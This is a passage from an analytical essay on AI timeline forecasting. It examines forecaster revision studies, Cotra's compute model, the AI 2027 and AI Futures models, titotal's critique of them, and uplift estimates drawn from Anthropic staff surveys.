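Rosenberg and colleagues also considered each crux separately and didn't ask what participants would conclude from several surprises at once. If ten cruxes each closed 5% of the remaining gap, together they would close about 40% of the original gap. That figure is optimistic, because the answers to many of the questions would overlap.

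### Small revisions on questions that resolve soon

Forecasters who revise in small steps may still be accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Participants couldn't see each other's forecasts and could revise their own at any time until a question resolved. A forecaster who entered 25%, 25% again, 45% and then 9% had one "confirmation" (the repeated 25%) and an average revision of 28 percentage points.

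The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, while the least skilled tended to re-enter their first forecasts or make rare, large changes. Those who made small revisions were more accurate because their initial forecasts were better, so making small revisions may not help someone who starts from a bad forecast. Forecasters who revised often did improve over time.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they randomly assigned about half of their subjects to an hour of training in forecasting. They report in Scientific American that the trained group revised more often and in smaller steps than the control group, and made more accurate forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that the smaller revisions statistically accounted for part of the training's effect on accuracy. An experiment that changed only the size of people's revisions would give stronger evidence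 that smaller revisions improve accuracy.

These results may not carry over to questions that resolve decades later. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days, and Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on forecasting covers horizons of up to two years. People who forecast such questions regularly learn how accurate they were. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2060 gets no such feedback on the date itself, and a long series of small revisions could reflect either careful updating or slow drift.

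A sound forecaster also has less reason to revise a forecast in any one month when the question resolves far in the future. Under Augenblick and Rabin's rule, expected movement, measured in squared changes, equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecast of 25% has an uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If that uncertainty fell to zero at an even rate between spring 2023 and 2100, eight weeks would remove about 0.2% of it, or 0.00037. The typical revision over those weeks would be the square root of this, about two percentage points, whereas the concerned group's median fell by five.

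### Why the arguments had so little effect

Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that people look for evidence confirming their views when they face little risk of embarrassing feedback. They point out that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimates do suggest that these participants had not fully absorbed other people's views, but the extreme long-run forecasts fit an honest disagreement about the distant future just as well. In the 2023 experiment, both sides could summarise the opposing arguments well, which makes simple inattention unlikely.

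Perhaps most participants had already heard the arguments. When teams in the 2022 tournament explained their AGI forecasts, they cited the speed of recent progress, the possibility that larger models would keep improving, and the opinions of other forecasters, none of which would have surprised an AI expert. An audience survey offers some support. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, questioned 89 people before and after a Harvard event at which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction:

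| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their risk estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

We would expect this pattern if arguments change people's minds mainly the first time they hear them. But the audience had chosen to attend, some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and only two people in the expert row changed their answers. Familiarity with the arguments also doesn't explain the 2023 sceptics' result well. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, including reading and expert discussions designed to fill gaps left by the tournament, but their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

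Disagreement about fundamentals better explains the participants' behaviour. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. Events before 2030 could not easily refute either starting point. Participants could therefore understand an argument and still give it little weight.

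Stubbornness may have contributed, since the experiments can't distinguish a reasonable prior from one that someone refuses to give up. But the sceptics had said that demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. The superforecasters on LEAP later behaved in much the same way, raising their forecasts of AI's impact after months of rapid progress.

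## Trend models from Cotra's compute estimates to AI 2027

The forecasters in those experiments mostly judged dates directly. Others calculate a date from measured trends, so a critic can change one assumption and see how much the date moves. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model of this kind in 2020. She compared how much computation developers could afford with how much a very powerful AI might need. The *AI 2027* team instead extrapolated METR's time horizon. Both dates depend heavily on a few growth rates for which there was little data.

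### Cotra's compute model

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive. She instead forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is an easier milestone than HLMI because such software could complement human workers without beating them at every task.

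The model starts with the number of arithmetic operations that developers would need to train a transformative AI using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this number, so Cotra made several guesses from biology, which she called anchors. Some start from the computation done by a human brain, and one from all the computation done by animal brains over evolution. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she divided 90% of her probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

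She then projected how many operations developers would be able to afford, given their budgets and the falling price of computing. Better algorithms also reduce the operations needed for a given result, so she combined the two trends into growth in effective compute. If training requires R operations with 2020 methods, developers could afford C operations in 2020, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

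t = log(R / C) / log(g).

GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* If a transformative AI needs 10³⁵ operations and effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, roughly as Cotra assumed, closing the gap takes 21.6 years. Raising the requirement a thousandfold adds only 5.4 years, but keeping it at 10³⁵ and raising the growth factor to 10.7 shortens the wait to 11.7 years. Cotra's calculation spread the requirement over many orders of magnitude and allowed spending growth to slow as it approached economic limits, so her dates were later than this example suggests.

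Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that developers could afford the necessary training by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She thought the near-term figures were too high, because developers would also need data and time for testing, and the long-term figures too low, because someone might find a different route. For the decades in between, she treated the figures as a rough forecast of when the AI would arrive, and her own median was 2050. When she announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were still "very much in flux".

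### The revision of 2022

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median ten years earlier:

| Transformative AI by | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | | 15% |
| 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| 2040 | | 50% |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% |

One of her three main reasons was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, which reduces the computation required. This is a change of definition as much as a response to evidence, so some of the ten-year shift doesn't reflect an expectation of faster progress.

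She had also become more confident that developers could train such an AI on short tasks. If an AI has to work for days before anyone can tell how well it did, each training example requires far more computation than one that takes seconds. The third reason was that the field had advanced surprisingly fast. She weighed these reasons against possible regulation and the huge investment that would be needed.

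Cotra's revision was less uniform than the change in her median suggests. Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 more than doubled, but her probability by 2050 rose by only ten percentage points. That was enough to move the median from 2050 to 2040 because her new forecast rises by only about one percentage point a year between those dates.

### The same models with other people's inputs

Hadshar ran Cotra's model with some inputs taken from superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament, but kept Cotra's estimates of the computation required. The chance that the necessary training would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median year moved to around 2080.

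Epoch AI released a similar model, the Direct Approach, in May 2023. It replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation used to train it. In a second analysis, Hadshar compared Epoch's default inputs with those from the tournament:

| | Epoch's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
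| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

(Hadshar also gives Epoch's range for algorithmic progress as 0.35–0.75 in one place. Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals and the tournament's are 90% intervals.) Changing three inputs moves the median by 29 years, and spending growth has the largest effect. If the superforecasters' $35 million grew at 11% a year, the top of their range, the largest training run would still cost less than $600 million in 2050. Some of the superforecasters thought training costs had stayed near $10 million for years, or that the recent spending had been researchers showing off.

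The comparison is less fair to the superforecasters on algorithms. The tournament asked how much more efficiently computers would learn to classify a standard set of images, which is much narrower than progress at the frontier of AI. A correct answer to that question could still be a misleading input to the Direct Approach.

With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves gave 3.8% in the follow-up survey. The survey's definition, based on economic growth, was probably harder to satisfy than the model's milestone. Even so, such a large gap suggests that most of them rejected the idea that enough computation brings transformative AI, or had never considered what their separate answers implied together.

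### The growth rate that Cotra underestimated

By 2026 forecasters had better data on Cotra's inputs. Astral Codex Ten reports a comparison by John Crox, who used figures from Epoch. It also covers a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, who allowed for AI speeding up its own development and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The assumed growth in affordable compute below is the total divided by the assumed algorithmic progress:

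| Growth factor per year | Assumed | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months, or fallen by a factor of 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress because researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task that no AI could yet do.

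Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the error in algorithmic progress, and the choice of AlexNet for the rest. Later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the easy improvements, while much more was left to improve at the frontier.

Crox's corrected inputs bring the date in Davidson's model forward to 2030, which illustrates how much one poorly known input can change the forecast. Astral Codex Ten counts the new date in the method's favour because it is close to what forecasters now expect. But this agreement is weak support, since nobody yet knows the true date.

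Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed this weak point at the time. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that the forecast was too confident because it used single numbers instead of ranges for rates such as algorithmic progress. With ranges, the model would have given more probability to early dates. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

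Another forecaster recalled changing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet to match his own views and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if one model can produce either 2030 or 2050, the intuition must come before the parameters. The forecaster answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both accounts can be true, in which case the published date partly reflects what its author already believed.

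### Extending the time horizon

The forecast behind *AI 2027* uses two models, described by Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*. Both give a date for the superhuman coder (SC), and both leave out catastrophes and deliberate slowdowns. The simpler one extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the length that an SC would need. Each run of the simulation draws its inputs at random from ranges like these:

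| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | none |
| Horizon required, Lifland | 10 years | 1 month – 1,200 years |
| Horizon required, Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours – 2 years |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5–9 months |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5–30 months |
| Lead of internal over public models | 1.2 months | 0.25–6 months |

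A working year here is 2,000 hours. Most inputs follow a lognormal distribution, whose median is the square root of the product of the two ends of the range. The published medians match this formula, apart from rounding. For example, the formula gives 4.7 months for a doubling time that ranges from 2.5 to 9 months, and the published median is 4.5.

Lifland thought that an AI able to do real projects of about six months would be enough, but he raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are easier than real work, with clearer feedback, and because the people METR timed were often neither the best experts nor familiar with the code. Jurkovic relied more on the fact that those people themselves managed only about 90 minutes on that scale, so an AI with a horizon much shorter than ten years might outperform engineers.

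### Why shrinking doubling times force an early date

Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that the time needed for each doubling would shrink, even before AI began to speed up AI research. In that case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹T = T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1.

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero and the sum approaches T / 0.1, or 10T, so infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028.

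Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic's requirement takes ten. Without any further adjustments, the median inputs give these waits from March 2025:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | 73 months (April 2031) | 45 months (December 2028) |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 37 months (April 2028) | 29 months (August 2027) |

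Lifland's requirement is almost eighty times as long as Jurkovic's. This delays the date by more than two years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months if it shrinks. Even raising the requirement from ten years to 1,200 years, the top of Lifland's range, would add about four months in the shrinking case. If the doubling time shrinks, then, the disagreement over what an SC needs has little effect on the date, though it ought to be central.

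Lifland and Jurkovic had two main arguments for expecting doubling times to shrink. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 but only 3.5 months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic also thought that a person who can do a one-month task needs fewer new skills to do a two-month task than a person going from a one-day task to a two-day task. There are too few data points to show whether doubling times are steadily shrinking, and a single switch to a faster constant rate fits about as well. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective describes such a switch around 2024, when developers began to let models reason for longer before answering.

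The simulation then speeds up AI progress to account for AI's help with research. Lifland expected a superhuman coder (SC) to multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by 8.5, and Jurkovic by 5.5, with smaller multipliers before then. In the model, half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power. Because of the speedup, even the runs labelled "exponential" grow faster than exponentially.

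A mistake in the code made this effect too strong. Halfway between a multiplier of 1.1 and one of 8.5, Lifland and Jurkovic had intended a value of

(1.1 − 1) × ((8.5 − 1) / (1.1 − 1))^0.5 + 1 = 1.87,

but the code left out the subtraction and addition of 1 and produced 3.06. When they disclosed the bug in December 2025, they estimated that it had moved the model's median by about nine months.

### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

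Lifland gives more weight to the other model, which he calls "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR built to take people about eight hours. It then adds time for everything else that an SC would need, in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
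| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last column combines the estimates of two professional forecasters at FutureSearch. The true median total is somewhat longer than each sum, because a few very long delays can outweigh many short ones. The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research. Without this speed-up, Lifland's median would be four years later.

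The shape of the horizon trend matters less here because the model uses it only for the first gap. With the median inputs, the horizon has to double about five times, which takes 15 months if each doubling takes three months and 12 months if each is 10% shorter than the last. But the estimates for most of the other gaps are little more than guesses. For work without ready-made feedback, Lifland multiplied three guessed ranges with the help of the AI model o3-mini and used a median of six months. If the ranges are lognormal, like most of the model's inputs, the median of their product is about four months.

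FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* calls the approach clever and endorses it, but forecasters using this model still reached different dates. The median for FutureSearch's forecasters was 2032, while Lifland's was December 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at listing the abilities a job requires, so they tend to discover new gaps after AI has crossed the old ones. A reply to that post argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real job, but concedes that people once made this mistake about chess. The allowance for anything overlooked is meant to cover this problem, but nobody has data on how large it should be, and FutureSearch's figure is almost three times Lifland's.

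### Titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 titotal, the computational physicist who later criticised the LEAP survey, published a critique of both models. He objected mainly to the curve with shrinking doubling times. Lifland and Jurkovic had given it 40–45% of the probability, but most of their arguments supported faster growth in general rather than this particular curve. They also gave no range of uncertainty for the shrinkage rate, although it determines when the horizon becomes infinite.

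Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. In the first, the *AI 2027* type, each doubling takes about 8% less time than the last. The second accelerates more gently. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite time horizon and the second gives one of a few months. METR itself had fitted only a plain exponential, and titotal thought so few points couldn't support anything more complicated.

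He also pointed out that the horizon becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value. A reader had changed the original simulation's starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which moved the median arrival date to 2035 but left the most common date at mid-2026. The new starting point requires 36 more doublings. At 4.5 months each, these take over thirteen years, but if each doubling takes less time than the last, they take only about eight months with Lifland's median inputs. The runs with shrinking doubling times therefore still produced the early peak.

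Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance that doubling times shrink, because the argument for shrinking is stronger for long tasks. He finds it plausible that going from a 100-year horizon to a 1,000-year one is much easier than going from one day to ten. This is a fair reply to the nanosecond example, but the original model didn't link the two. A May 2025 version added the link, along with a range for the shrinkage rate. The reply also doesn't help with the upper end, where the model is almost as insensitive to the horizon that an SC requires as it is to the starting horizon.

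Titotal found another problem by running the model backwards. The model implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. The bug disclosed in December probably explains the mismatch. With the intended formula, the multiplier can't fall below 1 in the past, so a present value of 1.1 would mean a speed-up of less than 10% since 2022.

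titotal discovered that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores. That curve predicted saturation in 2026, whereas the simulation used ranges that the forecasters chose by judgement: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The published tables listed these ranges, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily have believed the fitted curve produced them.

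The most embarrassing problems were in a graph of the time horizon in *AI 2027*, which team members also shared elsewhere. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph omitted METR's two earliest data points and showed the latest at 30 minutes instead of 15. Neither model produced the curve, and Lifland told titotal that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the models. The team had nevertheless cited a new data point near the curve as weak support for its forecast.

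Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and they awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They conceded several points:

- The graph did not closely represent a typical run in which an SC arrives in March 2027.
- One argument for shrinking doublings was wrong. Companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, which makes public progress look faster than it really is.
- The RE-Bench forecasts were inconsistent with the horizon trend, and the model might be better without that step.
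- They should have explained that the "exponential" runs also accelerate and that judgement had altered the RE-Bench dates.

They defended the use of judgement where data are missing and called the model the "least bad" one available. Lifland agreed that the choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary but found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also said that without built-in acceleration, an SC by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though still more than 10% likely if one accepted the rest of the model. In their reply, they first predicted that the critique would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later added that it plausibly would.

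Titotal is right that the data could not single out this curve, and that the original presentation made the forecast look more empirical than it was. But these flaws don't rule out 2027 or show that a later date is better supported. His own examples of curves that arguably fit the data put an SC anywhere from less than a year away to never. A forecaster who has to act must choose how to weight such curves, and publishing the weights at least lets others dispute them. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

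### From model output to stated dates

None of the forecasters simply adopted the output of a model. Their median dates for an SC in April 2025 were:

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon model | August 2027 | 2027 | |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps model | December 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Stated forecast | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Every stated date is later than the model dates above it. FutureSearch explains that forecasters working within a model struggle to consider every factor, and that both teams saw a significant chance that something outside the model would greatly delay the SC. Lifland allowed for undiscovered mistakes and also gave some weight to other methods, which mostly pointed to later dates.

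His benchmarks-and-gaps median moved from December 2028 to March 2030 in the May 2025 version, which used suggestions from Peter Johnson, and his time-horizon median moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change in both was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research, which added eight months to one and thirteen to the other. In stating 2030, he had allowed for a correction of about this size, although he couldn't have known where the errors were.

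Kokotajlo based his original median of 2027 on arguments about training AI to act more independently and on a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028, leaving 2027 as his mode. He says the team would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible.

The model was therefore partly a check on a date the team had already chosen. One commentator familiar with the drafts compared it to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post. Kokotajlo thinks this undersells the modelling, since the team worked on the story and the research in parallel for months and revised both. Lifland says he tried not to tune the inputs to fit his existing beliefs but probably did so to some extent.

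Still, the modelling moved the forecasters' dates in both directions. An early version gave shorter timelines than Lifland had expected and helped bring his AGI median forward to 2032 in December 2024. The finished version was a significant part of why Kokotajlo's median moved to a later date. These changes suggest that the two men were not only looking for support for the dates they already held.

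## How the AI Futures Model turns trends into dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the two *AI 2027* models with a single one, the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress from today's coding assistants to superintelligence. Much of the dispute about its dates concerns how capable an AI would have to be to reach an early milestone, the automated coder (AC). The project at first estimated this using only METR's time horizon, but since August 2026 it has also used coding uplift and company revenue.

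### From effective compute to an automated coder

Like Cotra's model, the AI Futures Model tracks effective compute, which counts better software as extra computing power. It uses its authors' projections of computing power and staff numbers to calculate how much research the leading company can do at each moment, and how much more efficient that research makes the company's software.

Next, the AI Futures Model estimates how much effective compute an AC needs. The December version measured how the time horizon had risen with effective compute, then extended that relationship to the horizon its authors thought an AC would require. Because the horizon depends on effective compute rather than directly on time, a shortage of chips or investment in the 2030s would slow its growth too. To count as an AC, an AI using 5% of the company's computing power must get as much coding done on its own as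 today's human coders would without any AI.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as much effective compute as the last. Suppose that the horizon is now one hour, that a doubling takes 5.5 months, and that an AC needs Lifland's 125 working years. That is about 18 doublings, which would take just over eight years at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 8% less time than the one before, the total falls to under four and a half years. The gap is wider in the full model because computing power and staff grow more slowly in later years, which delays the late dates further. Thomas Kwa, who reviewed the model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), found that this parameter, one of 33 in the model, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049.

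As effective compute approaches the AC level, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks. The share follows an S-shaped curve that by default levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at a finite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always do some coding better than AI, which the authors consider unrealistic. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, which improves its software and so raises effective compute again. This feedback is limited because experiments need computing power as well as code, new ideas become harder to find, and AI can make up only slightly for a shortage of human labour on the tasks it can't yet do.

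After the AC, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has to match the best human researcher in taste. From then on, AI improves itself faster and faster only if its taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the median inputs of December 2025, taste did not improve quickly enough. If it were the only thing improving, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings became shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the *AI 2027* version, each doubling had taken about a third less time than the one before.

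As in the *AI 2027* models, each simulated run uses randomly drawn values for its uncertain inputs. Some of the draws are now correlated, so if AI quickly gets better at coding in a run, its research taste will probably improve quickly too. The resulting distribution of dates has a long late tail, partly because a run that has not reached a milestone by the early 2030s continues with slower growth in computing power and staff.

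In comments collected by AI Futures Project, a reader of the August update pointed out that the website gave two dates for each milestone. With Kokotajlo's uplift inputs, one page put the AC in November 2027 and the SAR in June 2028, while another put them in October 2027 and November 2028. The first pair probably comes from a single run with every input at its median, and the second gives medians over many runs. The two dates differ more for the SAR, whose 10–90% range extends to September 2036.

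### What comes from data

The authors admit that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses:

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Time horizons so far | METR's tests |
| Future computing power and staff | Rough projections from recent growth |
| Horizon that an AC needs | Judgement |
| Whether horizon doublings get easier | Judgement |
| Current coding uplift | Judgement, informed by staff surveys and an experiment |
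| How fast AI's research taste improves | Judgement, informed by how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other skills |

The forecasters also revise their judgements when new data arrive. In August, after seeing unpublished tests of research taste by P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his estimate of the value of a top researcher's experiments from 3.7 to 4 times that of a median researcher's. Kokotajlo's estimate was already about 4, and he did not change it.

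### Horizon, uplift and revenue

By August 2026, AI Futures Project thought the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether each doubling is easier than the last.

Both problems had come up in the AI Futures Project's exchange with a physicist who read the December post. The physicist argued that a software engineer might spend only ten years of a career writing software, so an AI that could reliably do ten-year tasks would already be superhuman, and that even one-month tasks might be enough. The physicist also denied that a finite system could have an infinite horizon. Kokotajlo replied that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length, and no finite horizon describes such an AI, so the trend has to bend upwards at some point. But he accepted that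 a plain exponential with a lower requirement was a reasonable alternative.

Someone who rejects the accelerating trend can still expect an AC sooner than someone who accepts it, if they also set a lower requirement. In the example above, a one-month requirement takes 7.4 doublings, or 41 months at a constant pace, while a 125-year requirement takes 53 months with shrinking doublings.

The uplift method starts from estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers today and how quickly that speed-up is growing. The model uses them to calculate the effective compute at which AI could do all the coding by itself, so nobody has to guess the required horizon.

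The revenue method fits a curve relating the leading AI developer's annual revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index currently rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect the tenfold yearly growth of Anthropic's revenue to slow soon, so their medians for current growth are between fivefold and sevenfold. They then guess the leading company's revenue when it reaches the AC milestone.

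That guess has a large effect on the forecast date. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year and an AC corresponds to annual revenue of $2 trillion (both figures are invented). If revenue grows sixfold each year, the company would reach that level in 25 months, but it would take only 15 months if the threshold were $500 billion. In December the project left revenue out of its model partly because it was unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI, and this remains unclear.

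Readers objected that revenue can rise without much progress towards an AI that works without human coders, for example when suppliers finance their own customers. Competition could also hold revenue down while capabilities keep improving. The authors acknowledge some of this, noting that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Of the three methods, they give uplift the most weight, and Kokotajlo gives it about half of his total weight.

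### Working the uplift model

The authors also published a simpler version of the uplift method with only three inputs. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. If u is today's uplift, U the uplift that corresponds to an AC, and d the doubling time of the gain in months, the wait in months is

t = d · log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a starting uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take about 21 months, so an automated coder (AC) arrives around May 2028.

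Kwa's alternative model in METR's note suggests why the gain might grow exponentially. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest, the work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. The gain is then

1/(1 − f) − 1 = f / (1 − f),

which is the share f expressed as odds. Kwa assumes that f follows a logistic curve, on which these odds rise by a constant factor whenever effective compute rises by a constant factor. Steady exponential growth in effective compute therefore produces steady exponential growth in the gain. On the same formula, an uplift of 2x means that AI does half of the work, and 20x means 95%.

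Changing one or two of Kokotajlo's inputs gives these dates, counted from August 2026:

| Uplift today | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Wait | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
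| 2x | 9 months | 20x | 38 months | October 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The target matters least. The full model's median is 32x, and the authors use a slightly lower figure here because that model doesn't allow for AI completing coding tasks in less efficient ways than people do. The difference changes the date by less than four months. By contrast, the time horizons the two men required early in 2026 were more than five doublings apart.

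The nine-month doubling time follows from assumptions Kwa made in February 2026. He assumed that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. He also thought that raising the automated share from 50% to 73% would take 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute. Together, these figures imply that the gain doubles every five to fourteen months, with a midpoint of about nine. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range, although Kwa's share covers all AI research work, which AI may take over more slowly than coding.

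The full model places Kokotajlo's AC in October 2027 when it uses the uplift method, seven months earlier than the simple calculation does. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI approaches the AC level.

### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

The evidence for fast growth comes mostly from Anthropic, which asks its employees how much its models speed up their work. They reported a 1.25x speedup from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and a 4x speedup from Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, in April 2026. The gain above 1x (no speedup) rose from 0.25 to 3, a factor of twelve. That is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or about one every two months.

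AI Futures Project lengthens the two-month doubling time to about 3.5 months, because Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend of Anthropic's models on the capabilities index. It based the adjustment on when a model that strong would have appeared if Anthropic had stayed on trend. The adjusted figure implies a date around October 2026, about six months after Mythos Preview actually appeared. The correction is sensible if Mythos Preview was a lucky jump, but it removes some real acceleration if the model was the start of a faster trend. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate makes a faster trend more likely.

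The two surveys are also hard to compare. The 1.25x figure is a median among employees selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean. A commenter on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a third survey, of 16 people who had used Claude Opus 4.6. Their answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with an arithmetic mean of 2.52x. Without the one answer of 8x, the mean would have been about 2.2x.

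Employees may well overstate how much their company's product helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, people systematically overestimated how much AI sped them up. But a constant bias need not affect the doubling time. If staff always report twice the true gain, both surveys are too high by the same factor, and the number of doublings between them is unchanged. If they instead always add 0.2 to the true gain, the true gain rose from 0.05 to 2.8, which is faster growth than they reported.

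The growth figure is too high only if the exaggeration has increased, though it would not have had to increase very much. A gain that started at 0.25 and doubled every five months would have reached 1.4 after the year or so of ordinary progress that Mythos Preview represents. Staff reported 3, which would overstate the later gain about twofold if the earlier figure was right. That seems quite possible with different samples and an impressive new model. Kokotajlo also chose five months partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, sensed that growth was slower than the surveys suggest.

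His estimate of current uplift is much lower than the staff's. Projecting his 2x for August 2026 backwards at five months per doubling gives 1.2x in September 2025, which is close to the first survey's result, but only 1.6x in April 2026, when staff reported 4x.

### Lower estimates

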